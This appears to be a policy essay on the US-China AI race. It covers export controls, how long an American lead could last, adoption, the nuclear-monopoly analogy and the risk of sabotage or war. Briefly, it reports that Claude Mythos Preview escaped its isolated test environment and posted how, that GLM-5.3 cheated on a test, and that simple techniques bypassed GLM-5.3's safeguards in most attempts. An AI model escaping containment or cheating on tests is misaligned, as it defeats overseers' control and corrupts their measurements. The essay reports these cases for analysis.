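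Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would be far more damaging because it could erase the lead overnight. Chinese companies' public models have stayed months behind, which suggests the companies are not running stolen copies of the newest American models. A government could still use a stolen model in secret. Preventing theft requires isolated computers, strict limits on who can reach the weights and closer vetting of staff. These measures are expensive and slow research, so a company in a hurry has a reason to delay them.

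Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. The United States could restrict visas or stop people from joining foreign competitors, but American labs depend on recruiting from abroad. Harsh restrictions could send some of those recruits to China.

Smuggled and rented chips weaken the American advantage in compute. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Anthropic notes that this was legal as of May because export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Stopping both smuggling and remote access requires inspectors, checks on cloud customers and the cooperation of countries that profit from hosting data centres.

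Even if all these routes were closed, Chinese researchers would make many of the same discoveries themselves. scaling01 ranks Kimi K3 alongside Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. The United States cannot prevent such work, but it can limit how many chips Chinese labs have for experiments.

### Do export controls help?

The best evidence that export controls slow Chinese AI comes from Chinese companies. Executives at leading labs have named chip shortages as a main constraint and blamed the controls for them. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". These statements could be partly excuses for weak products, but they also embarrass the companies and contradict the official Chinese position that the controls are futile.

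Washington was already tightening the controls before Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026. New rules restrict Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres, the loophole that Anthropic had complained about in May. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these rules, together with stronger defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, are delaying Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

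The main argument against the export controls is that they speed up China's chip industry by shielding it from foreign competition, so that money that would have gone to Nvidia now pays for Huawei's factories and software. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began and that Chinese factories still lack the most advanced chipmaking machines. Chinese firms also struggle to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

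The controls could be making Huawei grow faster than it otherwise would, even though its output is falling as a share of Nvidia's. For the next two years, though, the chip shortage matters more than any extra effort it inspires. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are already five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The risk is greater over a decade, because by then China might have a complete chip industry that the United States could no longer restrict.

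The shortage of chips also gives Chinese developers a reason to use them more efficiently. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. Chip controls can't undo these improvements, and other countries with little computing power may find them attractive. American companies can also copy the improvements and apply them to many more chips.

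### Could the United States lock in 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic argues that acting on both chips and distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. Its paper doesn't derive the range, but a rough calculation gives some idea of what that lead would require.

Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In Tadepalli's figures, software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year and accounts for 46% of AI's progress, which implies that effective compute grows about 7.3-fold a year. Suppose both countries have equally good software and use the same share of their compute on their best models. Then:

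Lead in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(7.3)

| American compute divided by Chinese | Where the ratio comes from | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Installed compute in 2025 | 10 |
| 11 | Tighter controls | 14 |
| 25 | Huawei's output against Nvidia's in 2026 | 19 |
| 50 | Huawei's output against Nvidia's in 2027 | 24 |

The lead in the first row is longer than most tests have found, which we would expect if distillation and other leaks have been helping China. Going by the second row, tighter controls could produce a lead of just over a year if they also stopped those leaks. For the lead to reach 24 months, China would have to depend almost entirely on Huawei's chips, but it already owns many others.

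Faster progress would shorten these leads. If effective compute doubled in half the time, an 11-to-one advantage would be worth only seven months, though each month would contain more progress. But the calculation assumes equally good software, so it leaves out the compounding effect that Anthropic expects, which would lengthen the leads.

Even if Chinese progress stopped, the backward-looking lead would grow by only one month every month. If the lead is seven months at the end of 2026, it would reach 12 months by the end of 2027 only if Chinese developers advanced at less than 60% of the American pace. It could not reach 24 months by then, and would do so by the end of 2028 only if they advanced at less than 30% of the American pace.

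Moonshot's warning about its release schedule makes the lower figure believable. If Chinese progress as a whole fell to half the American pace, the lead would be 13 months at the end of 2027 and 19 months a year later. But Moonshot was describing a complete loss of overseas computing power, and a company that releases models half as often may make bigger improvements each time.

Anthropic's scenario uses the forward-looking measure, since China matches the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. On that measure, the lower end of its range would differ little from the 11 months that scaling01 projected for Mythos Preview. A lead of about a year is therefore a realistic aim, while two years would require nearly everything to go right. "Lock in" is too strong for either lead, because each would last only while the United States and its partners kept enforcing the controls and Chinese chipmakers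 failed to catch up.

### Where China leads

A lead in models is only one part of the competition. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* calls hardware the clearest American advantage and energy China's "expanding edge". Cheap, plentiful electricity lets China run less efficient chips at an acceptable cost, but it can't make up for chips that China doesn't have. That electricity would become much more valuable if China solved its chip shortage while American data centres were still waiting for power.

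China also has the stronger position in manufacturing and robotics. USCC argues that China's open models reinforce its industrial dominance, partly because data from their use helps developers improve the next ones. Stanford's AI Index also puts China ahead in robots, although it reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real-world tasks. If AI makes robots much more capable, China will find it easier to build them in large numbers because it has more factories and suppliers.

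The evidence on adoption is mixed. China's national "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in industries and public services from manufacturing to education, according to Kyle Chan's testimony to the House select committee on China. Chinese models are also often far cheaper. UK AISI estimated that a long cyberattack exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't get as far. USCC warns that American companies could lose the global contest for users. Yet Anthropic says businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than the best closed ones, and American companies have more money to invest. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion, according to Stanford's index.

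These strengths affect how much the American lead in models matters, though they don't shorten it. If capability levels off, adoption may matter even more than invention.

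## What is a lead worth if capability levels off?

If AI capability levels off, a country that is a few months ahead will end up with AI only slightly better than its rival's. Being first could still bring some benefits that outlast the lead, such as safer software and established customers. But a country's power would probably depend more on using AI widely than on building it early.

### Invention and adoption

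In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies how past industrial revolutions changed the balance of power. He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, mattered more than inventing something in a new industry and keeping most of the profits for a while, which is the usual explanation for how a country pulls ahead of its rivals. General-purpose technologies have uses across the whole economy, and no country can keep them to itself for long. Their benefits arrive slowly because businesses have to reorganise their work around them. The country that gains most is the one that spreads them through the most industries.

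Ding thinks countries differ in adoption mainly because of their "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers. A few brilliant people can invent a technology, but adapting it to thousands of workplaces takes far more people.

Ding illustrates the difference between leading in a technology and spreading it by comparing the United States with Germany before the First World War. Germany led in chemistry, and by 1913 its companies made nearly 90% of the world's synthetic dyes, which were among the most advanced products of the time. American companies were better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to another, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American output per person was about three-quarters of Britain's in 1870, but by 1913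 was 8% higher than Britain's and 45% higher than Germany's.

The United States might have overtaken Europe anyway, because it had abundant coal, iron and farmland, a huge domestic market and millions of immigrants. Ding examines three industrial revolutions, which are too few to separate the effect of adoption from other differences between countries. His cases do show that a country can lead the world in an advanced industry without becoming the richest or most powerful, but they give only a rough idea of how much adoption matters.

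Ding and Allan Dafoe extend the argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2021), using electricity as their main example. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect almost everything an army does, but only after a delay. They also expect armies backed by strong civilian industry to benefit most. If AI follows this pattern, a six-month lead will often end before the leader's armed forces have made much use of it.

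A simple calculation compares the economic value of a head start with that of faster adoption. Suppose AI eventually raises a country's output by 10%, and the gain builds up evenly until every industry has adopted AI. Ignoring other growth, starting six months earlier adds a total of 5% of one year's output, the same as finishing adoption one year sooner. Finishing adoption in ten years instead of 20 adds 50%.

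Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to build the skills AI requires, because it is better able to spread AI specialists throughout its economy. However, AI might do some of the adaptation work itself. If an AI agent can connect a hospital's records to a new scheduling system, the hospital needs fewer engineers. A country with weak technical education could then catch up faster than Ding's theory implies.

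### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) also expect AI's effects to depend on adoption, which they think will be slow. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

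They separate invention from innovation, which turns an invention into a useful product, and from diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, creating a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

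This argument does not require AI capability to level off, because AI's effects could arrive slowly even if models kept improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor made this clear after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when many disappointed users became interested in their essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that anyone who had changed their mind because of one disappointing product might not have understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, one impressive product would not refute it. They also acknowledge that people with contradictory views of AI can each find their own view obviously true, so it is important to identify evidence that would count against either.

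By late 2026, the claim that AI is a normal technology had become much harder to defend than the prediction that it would be adopted slowly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI*, engineers using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could wake up to "a complete, working exploit" that the model had built overnight. During testing, the model also escaped its isolated environment, connected to the internet and posted details of how it had done so. Electricity and earlier software did nothing comparable. Because AI progress has recently accelerated, it is also riskier to assume that the near future will resemble the past.

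The case for slow adoption remains strong in factories and hospitals, where mistakes can do serious harm and people have to change equipment or procedures. It is weaker in software, because Firefox's developers began using Mythos Preview within weeks. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence about how quickly businesses adopt AI.

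A short lead is worth most where a country can use a new ability almost immediately. For a government, the difference between software and the rest of the economy therefore matters more than whether AI is a "normal" technology.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had a much longer lead in nuclear weapons, a technology that seemed to change everything. It tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and its monopoly lasted just over four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Espionage helped the Soviet Union catch up, and its first bomb closely copied the American plutonium design.

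American leaders hoped their atomic monopoly would win concessions. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected it to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with over Eastern Europe. When foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb, and the meeting ended without agreement.

In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first, and the two sides never agreed.

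The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. President Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain, although these planes could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade continued for another ten months while American and British aircraft supplied the city.

The nuclear monopoly did bring some benefits. It probably hastened Japan's surrender, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. It also helped the United States shrink its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.6 million by 1947 while still offering Western Europe some protection. The bomb may have deterred a Soviet attack, but there is little evidence that Stalin was planning one. It did not loosen his hold on Eastern Europe, and communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in 1948.

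An AI lead might be more useful than the US nuclear monopoly was. The United States had only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and it could not plausibly threaten to destroy Moscow over every dispute. A country can run many copies of an AI model every day for research, trade or spying. AI might also help develop the next technology, which a stockpile of bombs could not do.

In other ways, the United States was in a stronger position during its atomic monopoly. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, while China already has AI about as good as American AI was a few months ago. China can also destroy American cities, which the Soviet Union could not do in the 1940s. The monopoly is only one case, but it gives reason to doubt that a brief lead in AI would force a major power to give up anything it considered vital.

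The United States benefited from its ability to produce nuclear weapons long after it lost its monopoly on them. For most of the 1950s, it had roughly ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union because it had built a much larger industry to make them. Historians still debate how much that superiority helped in later crises.

### A few months with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave the United States a short lead in cybersecurity when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that it improved on earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and put the model around seven months ahead of the trend.

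Several commentators expected the lead to last longer than it did. The Council on Foreign Relations relayed reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. But UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, had made one of the largest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing. The blogger foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, thought open-weight models would realistically take one to two years to catch up. A Chinese commentator translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* called it an illusion to expect other companies to catch up soon.

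Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 18 weeks after Mythos Preview. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By late September, Anthropic's researchers had concluded that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the models they had been preparing for "have now arrived".

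The American head start therefore lasted a little over four months, or nearly six counting the weeks when only Anthropic's employees had access. In July, scaling01 had projected that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Mythos Preview, but that forecast was about general ability. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A follower can evidently catch up in one militarily useful skill well before it catches up in everything else.

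GLM-5.3 may still be somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes it as close to the American model rather than equal to it. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, but that benchmark covers known vulnerabilities, and an attacker often needs to find new ones. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks, but also that it broke the instructions in a separate test. Cheating can inflate a model's scores and make a follower look closer to the leader than it is.

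Anthropic used its head start for Project Glasswing, which gave the model to several dozen organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Fasano and colleagues report that these trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

This benefit can outlast the lead, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after the rival catches up. New code will contain new flaws, but developers can check it with the same AI before releasing it. If the ability to find flaws levels off, well-maintained software could eventually become very hard to attack, since the attacker's AI would find little that the defender's had missed. Equipment that nobody updates would remain vulnerable.

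An attacker could also get lasting benefits from a few months' lead. It could steal secrets or install hidden access to power stations and telephone networks, which might go undiscovered for years. So it matters which country gets such a model first, even if the other has one by the end of the year.

But few organisations shared directly in the head start. foxphilip argues that middle powers are losing access to strategically important abilities because Anthropic chooses who can use the model. A hospital outside the programme benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but nobody has used the model to check the hospital's own systems.

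### Which benefits last?

The profits from having the best model are likely to fade. A leader can use them to pay for the next model, but if capability is levelling off, each new model costs more and improves less. Customers also have less reason to pay extra once a cheaper model can do the job. UK AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of cyber tasks that both completed every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. As AI levels off, a growing share of work will be tasks that the cheaper model can do just as reliably.

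An advantage in compute would last longer. If American and Chinese models were equally good, a country with five times as much compute could run about five times as many AI workers. It could use them to test more drugs, inspect more software or analyse more satellite images. This advantage depends on chips and the electricity to run them, so it would last until China could make or buy enough chips of its own.

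Customers can also stay with a supplier after it loses its lead, because rebuilding a business around another supplier's tools is expensive. The undersea telegraph shows how long such an advantage can last. British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's cables in the early 1890s, four decades after laying the first successful one across the English Channel. When war began in 1914, Britain cut Germany's cables and could intercept many of the messages that Germany then had to send by other routes. Britain had this power because it had built and maintained a network that other countries found convenient to use.

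AI companies may find it harder to keep their customers. UK AISI notes that users can adapt an open-weight model to their own needs and run it privately, and that its developer cannot later change or withdraw it. A foreign government that fears losing access to American AI might therefore prefer an open-weight model, even if it is slightly worse. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public gave defenders time, but it also gave excluded countries a reason to look for alternatives.

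Standards can last even longer than customers' habits. If AI agents from many companies use the same method to identify themselves or make payments, all those companies will have to cooperate to replace it. The country with the best model has a better chance of setting such a standard, but it still has to persuade others to adopt the standard while it is ahead.

A temporary military lead could have permanent consequences if a war broke out during it. When the United States tested the atomic bomb, it was already fighting Japan and had bombers ready, and it used the bomb three weeks later. If the bomb had been ready a year later, the war might have ended without it. A better AI model could similarly affect a battle over Taiwan, and the winner might keep the island long after losing its AI advantage.

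A war is unlikely to begin during a short lead. If the chance of war between the United States and China is 2% each year and the timing is random, the chance that one begins during a particular six-month lead is about 1%. Losing such a war would be bad enough to justify some investment in staying ahead, but the benefit is much smaller than if every lead brought victory.

The rival would also be fighting with capable AI. Anthropic tested models on intelligence and weapons-development tasks and found that open-weight models were behind the best ones but often still worryingly capable. The company expects even models well short of the frontier to have military uses. An army that has trained with an older AI system for years might fight better than one that has just received the newest.

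### If the ceiling is high

AI capability could level off far above human ability. American and Chinese systems might then be nearly equal, with each able to design dangerous pathogens or break into poorly defended networks. Neither country would have a decisive advantage, but both could do enormous damage, and either could lose control of its own AI. A small lead would matter much less than how powerful both systems were.

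A ceiling would also let other countries, companies and eventually criminals catch up with the leaders. Safeguards can quickly become irrelevant along the way. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or see how people use them.

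AI would be less dangerous if its capability levelled off near that of human experts, although millions of AI systems working at that level without rest could still transform an economy or overwhelm a poorly protected one. Governments can't count on capability levelling off that low. Anthropic, for one, does not expect a plateau soon.

### Adoption, defence and resilience

If AI capability levels off, governments should spend more on using AI well than on building the next model a few months sooner. Ding's work suggests teaching practical AI skills at ordinary universities and technical colleges as well as funding elite research. Governments could also help small businesses adopt AI and modernise their own records and services. They should judge results by outcomes such as shorter hospital waits or cheaper construction, because buying AI subscriptions doesn't show that people work better.

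Defenders need early access to the strongest cyber models and money to fix the flaws those models find. Many of the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software have neither. Open-weight models are only months behind on cyber skills, so a programme that takes a year to fix critical flaws is too slow. Extending early access to allies would protect the foreign systems that Americans rely on and give those countries less reason to turn to Chinese models. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre already urges organisations to get basic security right and use AI in their defences.

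Some attacks will succeed anyway. Hospitals and power companies therefore need backups that an intruder can't reach, and staff who can run essential services by hand. Faster detection of new diseases and spare capacity to make vaccines would help against both natural pathogens and those designed with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend resilience, which would remain useful even if their view of AI proved wrong.

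Export controls still make sense if capability levels off, because more compute lets a country run more AI even when its models are no better than its rival's. A crash programme to reach the ceiling first is much harder to justify. It might give the United States new abilities a few months sooner, but China would soon have them too. The same money could train engineers and repair software that Americans would use for years.

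## Could racing provoke sabotage or war?

Racing could provoke an attack if a rival government believed that the United States was about to gain power that nobody could check afterwards. Open war between nuclear-armed countries over AI is unlikely. Covert sabotage is more plausible because it takes fewer resources and a government can deny it, but it could escalate.

### Why a declining state might attack

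War destroys things that both sides want, so the side that expects to lose would usually do better to give up roughly what it would lose by fighting. Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" gives two main reasons why rational governments fail to reach such deals and fight instead. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both reasons to superintelligence.

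One reason rivals might go to war is private information. Each side knows more about its own strength than its rival does, and has an incentive to exaggerate it. AI makes this worse, because satellites can show the size of a data centre but not what its software can do. Rendall and colleagues add that two countries might go to war each expecting to win, with one unaware that hackers had already compromised its systems.

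The other reason is a commitment problem, which arises when one side is about to become much stronger. Suppose a declining country and its rising rival dispute something worth 10 units a year for ten years, or 100 in total. The declining country has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 15 units by fighting, whoever wins. War is worth 60 − 15 = 45 to the declining country and 40 − 15 = 25 to its rival. Any lasting division that gives the declining country between 45 and 75 would leave both better off than war.

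Now suppose a new technology will let the rival take 90% of the benefits from the second year on. The most the rival can offer now is the whole first year's benefit, worth 10. After that the declining country can expect only 1 a year, so peace is worth 19 to it, compared with 45 for war. The rival would gladly promise more, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

A war is preventive if a state starts it because it fears a future loss of power. Katzke and Futerman call attacks on AI projects pre-emptive, but most of the attacks they describe would be preventive, because the attacker would fear that loss rather than an imminent attack.

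The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that great powers tend to start major wars when they are still strong but expect a steep decline. His best-known case is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that Russia's growing army and railways would soon make Russia too strong to defeat. Historians disagree about how much this fear explains the war.

Superintelligence could create an extreme commitment problem. Other countries can normally punish a state that breaks its promises, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have nothing to fear from them. Delaney thinks there is a more than 50% chance that building superintelligence alone would give a country such an advantage. A reader who had investigated the same question replied that the chance was below 10%. If people who study the subject disagree this much, two governments could easily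 disagree as well.

The example also shows how nuclear weapons discourage preventive war. If losses from the war were 60 instead of 15, fighting would be worth nothing to the declining country, and it would accept the 19. A government would therefore be tempted to attack a nuclear-armed rival only if it thought it could keep the fighting limited.

### Steal it or stop it

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing also give a reason not to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments understand this. If both are true, an American project to build it would threaten China's survival as an independent power, since a finished system could make Chinese nuclear forces useless. China would then have a strong reason to steal the technology or stop the project.

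The United States gains little by hurrying if Chinese spies succeed, because China then keeps pace. If American security stops them, China may attack. Tighter security could even make an attack easier, because it would probably concentrate the project in a few guarded places, leaving fewer targets.

Katzke and Futerman think China might attack data centres and chip factories with malware or conventional missiles, betting that Washington would not risk its own cities by replying with a nuclear strike. They argue that having these non-nuclear options makes an attack more likely. To have any hope of stopping the superintelligence, China would have to attack before it was finished.

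They consider three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and reject each of them.

China might not realise what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman answer that an unaware China would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. But Chinese companies could get close to superintelligence for commercial reasons while their government paid little attention. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. The United States could not rely on this scepticism for long, though, particularly while its own officials talked publicly about global dominance.

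Washington might instead try to keep its progress secret. A crash programme would use enormous amounts of electricity, chips and skilled labour, so Katzke and Futerman expect China to notice it. IAPS also doubts that American security could stop China from following technical developments inside the project. But software is much easier to hide than buildings, so China might know about the project but misjudge how close it was to success, and either attack too early or wait too long.

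China might also hold back from sabotage or war because it thought it could win the race. Katzke and Futerman reply that this would require a dangerously close race, in which both countries put nearly all their AI resources into speed. The United States would then lose the spare time for safety that advocates of a lead hope to gain. Chinese models are currently close enough to American ones for Beijing to have some hope of winning, but a large and growing American advantage in compute would weaken that hope.

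These three conditions leave out other reasons for restraint. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might let the United States reach AGI first because they expect China to be better at using it. They would then have to believe that coming second is tolerable, and so reject the idea that the first country wins everything. Or they might accept that idea but hold back because they doubt an attack would work or fear the American response.

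Espionage might not let China keep up either, because China could steal an algorithm and still lack enough chips to make full use of it. Katzke and Futerman therefore show that a decisive American project would give China a motive for theft or attack, but they don't show that either would succeed or that an attack would be likely.

### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and colleagues think the same motive could make the world more stable. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a name that echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every government expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for AI dominance, none has much reason to attempt one. In the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predict that this will become "the default regime" as countries recognise the danger.

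They describe a ladder of measures, which a government would climb only as far as necessary.

| Measure | What the attacker does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the rival is building | Progress in software is hard to see |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to corrupt data, models or training | The damage may be small or temporary |
| Open cyberattack | Disables cooling systems or nearby power plants | The rival can make repairs and retaliate |
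| Physical attack | Strikes data centres | There are many targets, and the rival has nuclear weapons |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens things unrelated to AI | The conflict could become a general war |

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a racing country could not easily protect itself. Burying a huge data centre would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They also recommend putting large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they could avoid strikes on harmless projects. Perhaps AI systems could do the inspections without revealing a data centre's commercial secrets.

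Most objections to the proposal concern how it differs from nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress would be harder for governments to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Unlike a missile launch, an important new training method may leave no trace outside a company's computers. Inspections could help, but a government would have to accept them before it knew whether the threat of sabotage was credible.

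The trigger for an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that improve themselves with little human involvement. But companies are automating research gradually, and people still choose its direction, so there may be no clear point at which a project becomes intolerable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr sums up the criticism of the scheme that he and two RAND colleagues made in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). He doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold.

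A government could leave its red line vague. Mueller notes that a precise line lets an opponent come right up to it safely, while a vaguer one may keep the opponent further away. Nuclear powers have long used such ambiguity, but they could agree on what a nuclear attack was, whereas a vague threat against AI research might cover work that every large economy was already doing.

Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A defender of MAIM can reply that the attacker needs to stop only the most advanced project, and might do so by disrupting its electricity supply or the work of a few key people. This reply is more convincing while the largest training runs depend on a few sites. If developers spread the work across many data centres, an attack would probably do little more than delay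 the project.

A country losing the race might sabotage its rival even if that only delayed the rival's progress. Rehman and colleagues compare this to trading a rook for an opponent's queen. But retaliation makes such trades hard to plan. If the United States has five units of compute to China's one and each destroys half a unit of the other's, the American advantage rises from 5:1 to 9:1. China would gain only if it hit something much more important than what it lost.

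Mazarr thinks the threat of sabotage probably would not slow anyone down, especially if one side believed it could reach superintelligence before the other attacked. That side would have a reason to hurry and hide its work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, argued in 2025 that the scheme needed changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Delaney, although Delaney thinks a country might have a rational case for attacking. The two views are compatible, because sabotage can be tempting without being dependable enough to deter a rival.

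*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes almost the opposite approach. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for AI-enabled military threats, whatever the pace of AI progress. Rivals have less reason to attack if an attack would achieve little, and backup power and spare data centres do not directly threaten anyone. But these measures cost money and can slow development. They would also weaken the check that MAIM relies on, since a country with a well-protected AI project could race with less fear of sabotage.

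Whether to protect AI projects or keep them vulnerable to attack depends partly on which danger is greater. If an American or Chinese bid for dominance is close, keeping projects vulnerable might restrain it. If leaders are more likely to overestimate what AI can do, protecting projects is safer because it makes a mistaken attack less useful. The problems of detection and thresholds favour protection, at least until governments agree on inspections.

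### How likely is an attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios for a preventive war and judge its probability low in absolute terms. Their framework has four variables: the expected change in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think a conflict with the rival will happen anyway.

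There are some reasons to doubt that racing would provoke sabotage or war. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, leaders may expect to have time to catch up rather than a sudden change in power. An attack might not destroy the knowledge and talent needed to start again. The attacker could also lose its own AI industry, or its cities. And a government that thinks it can coexist with its rival has less reason to fight now.

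Rendall and colleagues add that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so many politicians will dismiss it as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless. One of Delaney's readers similarly expects commercial AI's military uses to appear gradually and to alarm governments less than a new missile would.

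Countries have launched preventive attacks, but rarely against nuclear powers. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, when neither country had nuclear weapons. American and Soviet officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the 1960s, but neither country did. A government considering a missile strike on American data centres today would face a far more dangerous opponent than any of these countries was.

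Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues suggests another reason for restraint. If AI makes hacking much more powerful, commanders may not know whether their own systems will work in a war. If both sides have this doubt, each may be more reluctant to start a complicated operation.

But leaders sometimes accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent a shift in power, as President Kennedy did when he blockaded Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if one side could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. That is also when a rival would have the least time to verify its information or negotiate.

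Smaller attacks are harder to deter. Mueller points out that nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but a state might hope to conceal a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or even an assassination. An operation that takes almost no resources can be worth trying even with a small chance of success. A government that uncovered one might retaliate against the wrong country, or feel it had to respond more harshly to prevent another.

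Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A follower would have to fight over a technology that might never work. A leader that already had AGI would know more about what it could lose, and might also have better weapons and intelligence for an attack.

An American lead might therefore tempt Washington to sabotage Chinese AI, rather than provoke China to strike first. The temptation can be resisted, since American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve their nuclear monopoly. But a plan to gain a decisive advantage and keep it would require some way to stop every rival from catching up, and a nuclear-armed rival might resist.

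### What happened in the war games

Some evidence comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which people play rival governments and companies. Players choose what to develop and how to compete or cooperate as AI becomes more powerful, and facilitators decide how events unfold. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

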